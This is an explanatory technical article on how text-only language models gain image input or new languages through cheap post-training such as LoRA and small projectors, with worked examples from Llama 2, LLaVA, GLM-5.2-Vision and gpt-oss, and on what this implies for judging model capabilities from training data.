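# Adding vision and new languages to text-trained language models, and what this means for controlling their capabilities

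## What training fixes in a language model and what it leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues from an enormous amount of text, most of it English for most models. A developer can still adapt a trained model to answer questions about photographs or converse in Swedish, using a tiny fraction of the computation that the original training required.

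This matters for AI safety because developers and regulators use a model's type and training data to decide which dangers to test for and whose access to limit. If a few hours of further training can widen what a model does, a description of its training data is less reliable for these decisions than it seems. How much less reliable depends on how much of the new ability the model had before the further training.

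### One model from start to finish

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is old by now but well documented, and its smallest version is a convenient example. That version has 7 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

Text enters the network as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 of them. For each token the network stores an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and all later layers work on these lists rather than the letters. The network's output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary of coming next. When a character has no token, the software splits it into bytes, so a sentence in Georgian can still go in, though in many small pieces. A photograph can't go in because the vocabulary has no tokens for patches of pixels.

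Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage. The network assigns probabilities to the next token in real text, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Meta did this over 2 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer.

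Everything after that is post-training. One common form is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 example conversations, all in English. They then repeated the run after replacing 200 of the English conversations with Spanish ones, and again with further languages. After the English-only run, the model often answered foreign-language requests in English. After tuning on two or three languages, it gave much more helpful answers in most of the languages tested, including some that were not in the 3,200 examples.

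They did not retrain all 7 billion weights to get this. They used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen (unchanged) and trains small added matrices. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the rank $r$ is the narrow dimension they share. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the addition counts. Take a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting Kew and colleagues chose, $A$ and $B$ together hold about half a million, or 3%. Across the whole network they trained about 2.3% as many parameters as the model has. The method can go much lower: *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, reports cutting the number of trained parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's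 175-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 10,000.

### What "cheap" means

Calling an ability "cheap" to add can mean that it takes little money, few trained weights, few examples, or little computation relative to pretraining. Reducing one of these doesn't always reduce the others by as much. LoRA, for example, greatly reduces the number of trained weights, but computation falls much less because every token still has to pass through the whole frozen network.

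For computation there is a standard estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the arithmetic. Running one token forward through a network of $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many. Training on $D$ tokens therefore costs

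$$C \approx 6ND$$

The estimate ignores some computation that grows with the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of $N$. For Llama 2 the embedding table is about 2% of the weights, so including it barely changes the result, which is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² operations.

| | Pretraining Llama 2 7B | Instruction tuning it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 trillion tokens | 3,200 examples, repeated, at most 131 million tokens in all |
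| Weights trained | 7 billion | about 160 million |
| Hardware time | 184,320 GPU-hours | about 16 GPU-hours |
| Computation (6ND) | 8.4 × 10²² operations | at most 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations |

The left-hand column is based on figures from Touvron and colleagues, and the right-hand column on figures from Kew and colleagues, who tuned their model on two gaming graphics cards for about eight hours. The tuning took at most 1/15,000 of the computation used in pretraining. The true share is lower because frozen weights need no updates, which saves up to a third of the work. At a notional dollar per GPU-hour, the tuning would cost $16 and the pretraining $184,000, although Meta's data-centre chips cost more per hour than gaming cards and do more computation in that time.

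These ratios all exclude the resources that went into whatever the developer reused. Sixteen GPU-hours are enough only for someone who already has the pretrained weights. Many people have them in this case, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify it.

Regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain other kinds of output, such as images from text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission's total is 7.5 × 10²² operations, the same figure 6ND gives. By that estimate, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 falls just under the threshold and the 13-billion-parameter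 version just over it.

### The assumption that data set the scope

Touvron and colleagues measured how much of their corpus was English, warned that the model might not suit other languages, and reported that testing so far had been in English. The strongest version of this reasoning is that a model trained only on English text can do only English text tasks, so its training data show what to test and what to restrict.

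There is a decent argument that a language model can learn only the abilities that help it predict its training text. Pretraining changes a weight only when the change improves that prediction. Training on English prose doesn't directly reward a network for telling a spaniel from a terrier in a photograph, or for putting a Finnish noun in the right case, and nothing would cause an ability to form if it never lowered the training error. If so, developers can use the training text to determine what a model could have learned. A developer who finds no Finnish in it can skip the Finnish tests, and one who wants a model ignorant of some branch of virology can delete the relevant papers before training.

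*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B during training and found that how often a fact appeared in the data was the main factor in whether the model could recall it, in any language. In the Llama 2 experiments, answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had little or no text in the pretraining corpus, stayed poor no matter how many languages were used in tuning. Manual inspection showed that most of these answers were nonsense that only looked like the right language.

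The premise that a model saw "only English" is nearly always false. Touvron and colleagues' language detector labelled 89.7% of the Llama 2 corpus as English and just under 2% as other languages. It could not classify the remaining 8.4%, part of which was program code. Because the corpus has 2 trillion tokens, even German's 0.17% share comes to roughly 3.4 billion tokens. Llama 3 had more than 5% non-English text, in over 30 languages, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). Even collections filtered to be English contain foreign text, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, concluded that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual. Monolingual training is possible at small scale. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audited the single-language corpora behind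 a family of small models called Goldfish and, in its nine main languages, found English in at most 0.1% of the lines of any non-English corpus.

"Text-trained" is a separate claim from "English-trained", and a more reliable one. A developer knows whether a model received images during training, but has to estimate how much of the corpus is English using imperfect software. A model trained only on text can be thoroughly multilingual, and one that takes images can handle little besides English. Evidence that a few billion stray German tokens explain a model's German therefore doesn't explain how a text-only model could come to handle images.

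### Input, skills and facts

A model's "scope" can mean the form of input it accepts, the skills it has, or the facts it can recall. People use these meanings interchangeably, but training fixes input form, skills and facts to very different degrees.

The kind of input a language model accepts depends more on how it is built than on its training data. Llama 2 takes only tokens because its embedding table has rows only for tokens. But the layers above the table operate on lists of 4,096 numbers, regardless of their source, so a developer can attach a component that turns an image into lists of the same length.

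For any given skill, such as summarising, comparing, counting or following an argument to its end, it is an open question whether the skill is tied to the language and medium of the training text. A network that learned to summarise from English articles might be able to summarise German ones in the same way, or it might have learned something specific to English articles. Answering this requires testing the model, because reading the corpus isn't enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models did worse on text unlike their training set, but by a roughly constant amount, so performance on familiar and unfamiliar text improved together. All of their test collections came from similar kinds of books and web pages, so the result is little evidence of how a model would handle Finnish and no evidence of how it would handle photographs.

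A model can learn a fact in one language and recall it in another. This complicates the inventory view even for facts, which seem to fit it best because a model can hardly recall an arbitrary telephone number it never saw. In the OLMo-7B study, the model could recall some facts in languages where they were rare in the training data, mainly because it had learned them in English. The transfer was clearest for relations involving named entities.

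The distinction matters in practice because safety measures act on different parts of a model's scope. A rule about models that accept images concerns the form of input. Deleting documents on a topic from the training data targets facts, and affects a skill only if the data had no other source for it. Testing in English samples skills and facts through only one form of input.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

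When a model does better after further training, the training may have elicited an ability the model already had from pretraining, or it may have taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) stress in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look exactly alike before the extra training, because the model fails the test in both cases. The difference matters because someone with little money and a handful of examples may be able to elicit a latent ability, while an absent one has to be taught, at a cost that is higher and easier to predict.

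They propose to tell the cases apart by measuring how much the model has to absorb. Take the training examples in order, and before each update record how improbable the model rated the correct answer, expressed in bits. Add these up over $n$ examples. Then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for $n$ fresh examples of the same kind:

$$\text{EDL} = (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n) - n\,b^*$$

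Here $b_1$ is the number of bits needed to encode the first correct answer using the weights just before the model trained on that example, $b_2$ is the same for the second, and so on, while $b^*$ is the average number of bits the finished model needs for each new example. The remainder, the excess description length, is the information that training added to the weights and that is useful beyond the training set. If the answers are random, this is zero however long the training lasts.

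Their simplified models show why elicitation can be quick. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". If a model can already produce either, one example is enough to establish which is wanted. Teaching often takes longer because the examples must cover many separate items. If a task depends on 1,000 items, such as words of an unfamiliar language, and each example shows one at random, it takes about 7,500 examples on average for every item to appear at least once.

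Experiments on real models are consistent with this. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure across several model families, found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. A similar pattern appears when models learn facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned code numbers for medical terms. After ten passes through the data, it had finished learning the pairings that the pretrained model already held but did not reliably produce. It continued learning the other pairings until the twentieth pass.

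Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead separate elicitation from creation by whether the model could already reach an answer within a realistic budget of attempts and search. Asking whether it could ever produce the answer is useless, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. On their account, much post-training only reweights what is already within reach, though the effect can look dramatic. In one standard form of reinforcement learning, the probability of a reply after training is proportional to its earlier probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. A reply that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by about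 $6.9\beta$. A benchmark would show a large improvement even though the model could already produce the reply before training.

Neither criterion gives a definite yes or no. Excess description length depends on the training method as well as the model, and Li and Liu concede that reachability has no unique measure and changes with the budget. The Llama 2 case is still fairly clear. The two hundred Spanish conversations contain no Swedish, so the model's ability to answer in Swedish came from pretraining. Part of the measured gain is an artefact of scoring, because Kew and colleagues gave the lowest mark to any reply in the wrong language. This also fits elicitation, since the multilingual examples brought no consistent gain on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter in any language.

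Image input is harder to classify as an ability that training created or one the model already had. No prompt could have made the text-only Llama 2 describe a photograph, so by Li and Liu's test, training created the ability. But if the network already has the concepts and can write the sentences, the added training may need to supply little more than a mapping from pictures to those concepts and sentences.

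## How an image is fed into a text model

The network that maps pictures to concepts can be very small. *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes how Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, added image input to GLM-5.2, an open-weight, text-only model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Baseten took the image-processing part of another developer's model and trained a network of about 50 million parameters to connect it to GLM-5.2. Baseten left GLM-5.2's own 744 billion parameters unchanged.

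### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user uploads an 896-by-896-pixel photograph of a dog and asks what breed it is. Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the page that accompanies the finished weights, gives nearly all the dimensions needed to follow that photograph through the model.

The software first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. MoonViT, the vision encoder that Baseten borrowed, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025). The photograph therefore becomes 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch contains 588 numbers.

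The vision encoder, which is a transformer like the language model, then turns every patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer can classify images very well when it receives patches in a sequence, much as a language model receives tokens. Each of MoonViT's 27 layers updates every patch's vector using the vectors of all the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect that the fur is on an ear.

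Developers train the encoder beforehand, usually using text as well as images. In the common method, which *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) describes, they adjust the encoder until an image and its caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared an encoder trained to fit language with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. DINOv3 is excellent at purely visual tasks, but training progressed slowly when it was attached to a language model. So when developers add vision to a text-only model with a language-trained encoder, some of the knowledge of which words go with which pictures comes from the encoder.

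Next comes the projector, the only part that Baseten trained. It takes each block of two by two neighbouring patches and joins their four vectors end to end into one vector $v$ of 4,608 numbers. Then it computes

$$h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v)$$

where $W_1$ has 4,608 rows and columns, and $W_2$ turns the result into 6,144 numbers, the length of a word embedding in GLM-5.2. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one. Together they hold 49.5 million weights.

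The photograph is now 1,024 vectors, each the same length as a word embedding. The software reserves space for them in the prompt with a row of placeholder tokens, between a marker for the start of an image and another for its end. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)*, a separate attempt to add vision to GLM-5.2, describes this convention. The software replaces the placeholders' embeddings with the image vectors, which don't have to equal the embedding of any word, and leaves the embeddings of the user's question unchanged. GLM-5.2 then runs as it would on any text of about a thousand tokens and produces its answer one token at a time.

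| Step | GLM-5.2-Vision, 896 × 896 pixels | LLaVA-1.5 (13B), 336 × 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 4,096 of 588 numbers | 576 of 588 numbers |
| Encoder output | 4,096 vectors of 1,152 | 576 vectors of 1,024 |
| After joining 2 × 2 blocks | 1,024 vectors of 4,608 | no joining |
| Projector output | 1,024 vectors of 6,144 | 576 vectors of 5,120 |

The right-hand column shows an image passing through LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied model from 2023, using the dimensions in *X-LLaVA* (2024). The encoder can be swapped too. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* attaches the encoder from Google's Gemma 4 to the same unmodified GLM-5.2.

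### The two-stage recipe

Researchers worked out this arrangement between 2021 and 2023. Frozen (2021) placed image vectors in the input of a language model with fixed weights and trained the vision encoder to suit that model. Flamingo (2022) kept the encoder fixed as well and added new layers inside the language model to process the image. BLIP-2 (2023) linked a fixed encoder to a fixed language model with a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former, trained on 129 million image-text pairs.

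Then Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, found that a single matrix $W$ could do the connector's job. Their model, LLaVA, joined an encoder called CLIP to Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. They trained it in two stages with the ordinary objective of a language model, next-token prediction:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\,(x_i \mid h_1,\dots,h_N,\; q,\; x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

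Here $h_1$ to $h_N$ are the image vectors, $q$ is the user's request, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the correct answer. The sum covers only the answer, so the model is not trained to predict the image or the question.

The first stage used 595,000 captioned images. The model was asked to describe each image briefly, and the caption was the correct answer. Training carried the error signal back through every layer of the language model to reach $W$, but changed only $W$. The loss could therefore fall only if $W$ produced vectors that the unchanged language model could already turn into a caption.

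In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained both $W$ and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that need reasoning. Text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples from the captions of each image and the coordinates of the objects in it, phrasing the questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture.

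*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5 later that year. It replaced the single matrix with the two-layer projector described above and increased the data to 558,000 captioned images and 665,000 instruction examples. The second layer mattered less than the data. On MME, a test of visual perception, adding a set of questions about images raised the score from 810 to 1,197, while adding the second layer raised it from 1,324 to 1,355.

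Other developers have kept the first stage and changed what comes after it:

| Model | First stage | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | projector only, on 595,000 captioned images | projector and language model, on 158,000 examples |
| Qwen3-VL | projector only, on 67 billion tokens | all three parts, on about 2.1 trillion tokens, then post-training |
| GLM-5.2-Vision | projector only, on 66,000 images with questions and answers | projector only, by reinforcement learning |

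The Qwen3-VL figures come from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The 2.1 trillion tokens used to add vision include plain text as well as images, and slightly exceed the whole pretraining corpus of Llama 2. Adding vision to a finished model can therefore mean anything from training a small connector to running a second pretraining.

Whether the language model has to change depends on how much the developer wants from it. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, reports that training LLaVA's projector alone was enough for chatting about pictures, though it took longer. Baseten took this approach further with GLM-5.2, a much stronger language model. For most of the first pass through the 66,000 images, the projector had not learned a mapping that GLM-5.2 could use. Then, around step 900, the loss dropped sharply. The training worked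 only with short answers. Baseten guesses that long descriptions contain wording GLM-5.2 would not have produced, which keeps the loss high however good the image vectors are.

After that stage, GLM-5.2 answered questions about images without its usual step-by-step reasoning. Baseten then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and again updated only the projector. The first four batches of 512 examples contained no reasoning. One example in the fifth did, and reasoning soon became common. Since the language model's weights hadn't changed, the image vectors must have begun to make reasoning more likely as well as representing the picture's contents. Liu and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 in which the connector had to control whether a fixed language model gave long or short answers.

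### Cross-attention, LoRA and descriptions in words

Flamingo's method keeps the image vectors out of the text sequence. Between the language model's existing layers, the developer inserts new cross-attention layers, through which each text vector $h$ can draw on the image vectors $V$:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CA}(h, V)$$

$\alpha$ starts at zero, so at first the new layer adds nothing and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then moves $\alpha$ away from zero, and the image begins to affect the model's output. The text sequence stays short even when the image is large.

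Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, compared cross-attention with placing the image vectors in the input. They trained both kinds of model on the same data, with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and cross-attention did much worse, especially at reading text in images and understanding video. Their explanation is that image vectors in the input sequence can exchange information inside the language model, which helps when a word stretches across several patches, whereas with cross-attention they never interact there.

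Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, cast some doubt on that. In finished models, they switched off the language model's processing of image vectors, including this exchange, and found a negligible effect on most tasks, even reading text. Both results can be right, since a model may need the exchange to train well but not afterward. But the comparison is weaker evidence about why cross-attention does worse than about whether it does.

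LoRA, which trains small added matrices, offers a compromise in the second stage. *SVIT* (2023) used both full training and LoRA here, and *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained the projector together with LoRA matrices on an otherwise frozen language model. LoRA saves memory, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its text skills. *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard recipe to two versions of Qwen3. The smaller one, trained in full, fell from 84.8% to 36.4% on a set of written mathematics problems. The larger one, trained with LoRA, still fell from 88.6% to 44.4%. Training only the projector avoids the problem, because the language model then handles prompts without images exactly as before.

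Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and gives it a text description of the image. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, with a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images. The small model describes the image and the question, DeepSeek-R1 replies with questions about missing details, and after at most five turns the small model gives the final answer. On MMMU Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.8% from the questions' text alone, the small model scored 39.8% by itself, and the two together scored 57.2%.

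Huang and colleagues first tuned the small model on 12,145 example questions with conversations. With GPT-4o restricted to text input as the reasoner, the pair scored 49.9% with this tuning and 49.1% without it, compared with 29.4% for the reasoner alone. Anyone who could send messages to the two models could therefore have obtained almost all of the gain without access to GPT-4o's weights, which are not public.

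Text descriptions can't capture every image, though. While preparing their training examples, Huang and colleagues attempted up to eight conversations per question and discarded the question if all of them ended in a wrong answer, typically because the image was too complex or abstract to describe. The errors on MMMU Pro included a sizeable group of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when it was given the image but got wrong when it had only the small model's description.

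Developers add speech in much the same ways. *Speech-Omni-Lite* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separately trained network to turn recordings into speech tokens, at 12.5 per second, and a projector to map them into the embedding space of a frozen model that already handles text and images. Tao and colleagues trained the projector first on about 4,000 hours of transcribed recordings, then on spoken questions with written answers. For spoken replies, they trained a second module that converts the frozen model's internal vectors into speech tokens. *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (Deria, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) skips the projector and gives a frozen model timestamped transcripts from Whisper, a speech recognition system. This needs no training and works well for spoken content, but transcripts leave out most information about how people speak.

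### Where the encoder and the language model fit badly

A projector works only if it puts image vectors where the language model can use them. In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) tracked one as it learned to do this. At several points in training, they found the word embeddings closest in direction to the vector for an image patch. For a picture of green apples, the matches changed from unrelated words such as "Arts" to "Green Apple".

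They then built a projector that can produce nothing except mixtures of word embeddings:

$$h = p_1 e_1 + p_2 e_2 + \dots + p_K e_K$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_K$ are the embeddings of 19,200 common tokens, and the projector chooses the weights $p$ for each patch. Because the weights are assigned to tokens rather than to one model's embedding values, the projector can be reused with other language models. Liao and colleagues trained it with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and reused it with Llama 3 8B, without repeating the caption stage and with little loss of quality.

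Yu and colleagues describe a much worse fit. They argue that image vectors remain far from text in the language model's early layers, so the model uses up those layers translating them. This is compatible with the apple example, because a vector can point more towards "apple" than towards any other word and still lie far from where word embeddings normally are. To fix this, they run the image vectors through a small 0.6-billion-parameter language model before passing them to the large one. This raised the average score on eight image benchmarks by 1.9 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3 points with a 32-billion-parameter one, and it reduced the damage to text skills.

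In the same experiments, the small model worked as well without prior image training as it did after training on a million visual examples. But when Yu and colleagues replaced its text-trained weights with random ones, the average across all their benchmarks fell from 53.0 to 38.7. Layers trained only on text are evidently a good starting point for translating image vectors.

Fan and colleagues describe the mismatch differently. In the models they examined, the useful image vectors resemble the vectors in a language model's middle layers more than they resemble word embeddings, and passing them through the earliest layers could make results worse. About 40% of image vectors carry no information about the particular image and can be removed without harm, while a single one of the remaining vectors can hold an object's identity, its colour and some written characters. Fan and colleagues attribute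 this uneven spread of information to the encoder's training, which matches whole images to whole captions, whereas the language model receives the encoder's output patch by patch.

Even good models use pictures less well than words. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in written questions with matching images, and accuracy fell in every model tested. Longer inputs alone changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point, so the added length does not explain the drop. The drop was much smaller when the inserted pictures were not natural images, which suggests that most of it comes from recognising things in pictures rather than from receiving input as images. Reasoning models lost less accuracy than others, and changing the prompt did not help.

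Fine detail is often lost before the image reaches the language model. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 30-pixel-high letter on a scanned page 3,360 pixels tall ends up 3 pixels high, and no later layer can recover it. The encoder loses more detail because training on captions doesn't reward it for keeping what captions leave out. Its output has enough space for that detail, since it contains more numbers than the shrunken image has colour values.

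One solution is to use more patches. Liu and colleagues cut large images into tiles, encoded each tile separately, and added a smaller copy of the whole image so that the model could still relate the parts. MoonViT instead accepts images at their original size, and GLM-5.2-Vision allows up to 16,384 patches, enough for an image of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels. The computation required grows quickly with the number of patches, so developers merge them afterwards. InternVL3.5, for example, reduces 1,024 patches to 256 vectors (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026).

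The DeepStack method adds further image features inside the language model, without lengthening its input. The original version took these features from higher-resolution crops of the image. Qwen3-VL takes them from three depths of the image encoder and adds them at the language model's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this supplies no extra pixels. When the developers of STEP3-VL tried DeepStack, their model learned faster but did not score meaningfully better on benchmarks.

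## What added vision costs and how good it is

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, a text-only model, on 16 June 2026. The company also makes models that accept images, but Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the latest of those is not open-weight. By July, Baseten had added image input to GLM-5.2.

### How much GLM-5.2 gets from a picture

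The model's projector was trained on 66,000 images and then by reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, the college-level test that Huang and colleagues also used. Baseten considers this performance equivalent to that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small commercial models.

The score is hard to interpret on its own, because a strong language model can answer many of the questions without seeing the images. Baseten's researchers measured this in a later paper. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, ran each test twice, once normally and once with the images removed and the text unchanged:

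| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image per question | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several images per question | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

The model could get about three-quarters of its MMMU-Pro score from the wording, the answer options and general knowledge. Images helped most when they held data that was not in the question's text. Adding them raised accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7%. Accuracy in art fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of only two answers, because each subject had about thirty questions. GLM-5.3, a newer version with a projector trained in the same way, gained more from the images, and its MMMU-Pro score rose from 41.9% to 62.9%.

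BLINK is a better test of vision because its questions are hard to answer from text alone. Typical tasks are judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera, or finding the same point in two photographs. On questions with one image, GLM-5.2 did very well on spatial relations and depth but poorly on most other tasks. On questions with several images, it did little better than chance. In 44.5% of those multi-image cases, it gave no answer that the scoring software could read, so the software picked an option at random. Lee and colleagues had trained the projector only on single images, and this did not teach the model to compare images.

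Some of these weaknesses are easy to reduce. Lee and colleagues trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of one task at a time. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at matching points across two photographs pasted into a single picture, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Performance on the other BLINK tasks did not get noticeably worse, and on most it improved slightly. A low score on a visual task is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do after a little more training.

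Lee and colleagues trained projectors for four sizes of Qwen3 and found the same pattern as Baseten, whose loss dropped suddenly near step 900 after a long plateau. Removing the images during the plateau raised the loss from about 0.9 to 4.0, so the language model was already getting a lot of information from the image vectors. This makes it less likely that Baseten's drop was the moment when its model began to use the images. The paper's GLM-5.2 run had no visible plateau, but its set-up differed from the Qwen3 runs in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

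### Where the name Stephen Hawking came from

Baseten showed its model a photograph of Stephen Hawking, and the model named him 26% of the time. The name "Hawking" does not appear in the data Baseten added in either stage of training, so the link between his appearance and his name must have come through the two frozen parts, which had already been trained separately.

GLM-5.2's training text surely included a great deal about Hawking, but text can't show what his face looks like. The ability to recognize it more likely comes from the encoder, which descends from SigLIP, a model Google trained in 2023 on images paired with text. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then trained the encoder further. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on an earlier model in the series, lists alt text among the training material. Alt text is the short description that a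 web page attaches to a picture, and it often names the person shown. Training on it rewards an encoder for telling Hawking apart from other people. The projector then had to map the encoder's vectors for his picture to vectors that GLM-5.2 associates with him, and it apparently learned to do this from pictures of other people and things.

The mistakes are consistent with this account. The most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer, all physicists, so the vectors seem to have conveyed Hawking's profession even when they didn't identify him. But a wheelchair or a blackboard in the picture could prompt both these guesses and the correct one, because GLM-5.2 was trained on descriptions of Hawking. A single photograph isn't enough to tell whether the model recognised his face or inferred his identity from such clues. Tests on tightly cropped faces, or with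 an encoder trained without any text, would help.

Lee and colleagues examined an easier case inside GLM-5.2, using photographs of dogs on grass. For each of the model's 78 layers, they calculated which direction an image vector must move to make the word "dog" more likely in the output, and did the same for "grass". They checked which of the two words each patch's vector favoured. The patches covering a dog favoured "dog" from layer 12 onwards. A simple classifier could separate object from background almost perfectly even before the first layer, and GLM-5.2's layers added very little to the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers pushed the dog's vectors in the "cat" direction, the model answered that the animal was a cat, so these directions affect what it writes.

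They conclude that the encoder and projector supply the concepts and GLM-5.2 translates them into words. This supports the idea that the Hawking result came from the encoder. But telling a dog from grass is much easier than telling one physicist from another, and the same analysis found only weak signs of early concepts in the smaller Qwen3 models.

The language model matters more for what happens after recognition. Lee and colleagues attached the same encoder to language models of different sizes, each through a projector of about 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3 scored 31.9% with 4 billion parameters, 45.3% with 14 billion and 43.4% with 32 billion. GLM-5.2 and the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra both reached about 57%, though their training set-ups differed from Qwen3's. The range was much narrower on BLINK's single-image tasks, from 44.4% for the smallest Qwen3 to 56.6%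 for Nemotron. A better language model makes better use of the visual information it receives, but it can't recover much of what the encoder and projector fail to pass on.

### Three budgets for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as open-weight, text-only models in August 2025. Outside developers have since added vision to them, using very different amounts of training.

An anonymous developer added vision to gpt-oss-20b in a weekend. The project, *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, connects a frozen encoder from Google to the language model through a projector with 16.5 million weights. After training the projector, the developer added LoRA matrices with another 8 million weights to the language model's attention layers. This took about seven hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and cost about $20, including failed attempts. A coding agent wrote the software for another 40 cents.

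The resulting model works, but badly. It answered about 40% of a 24-question test correctly, and with so few questions its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It read the name "Sultan" off a classroom whiteboard and recognised a map of the United States, but it also mistook an orange cat for a pig or a rabbit and described an orange sunset sky as blue. The developer says it "sees the gist, misses the details miserably" and blames the colour errors on training data made up largely of diagrams.

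MMMU-Pro would probably not have revealed the colour problem, because GLM-5.3's score did not fall when Lee and colleagues turned all the benchmark's images grey. A developer who relied on MMMU-Pro could release a model without noticing that it gets colours wrong.

autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* uses the larger model, again with its weights frozen. A connector of about 68 million weights links it to an encoder taken from another model. The training data consisted of questions about documents, diagrams, charts and photographs, with answers from a stronger "teacher" model. It scored 43.7% on MMMU.

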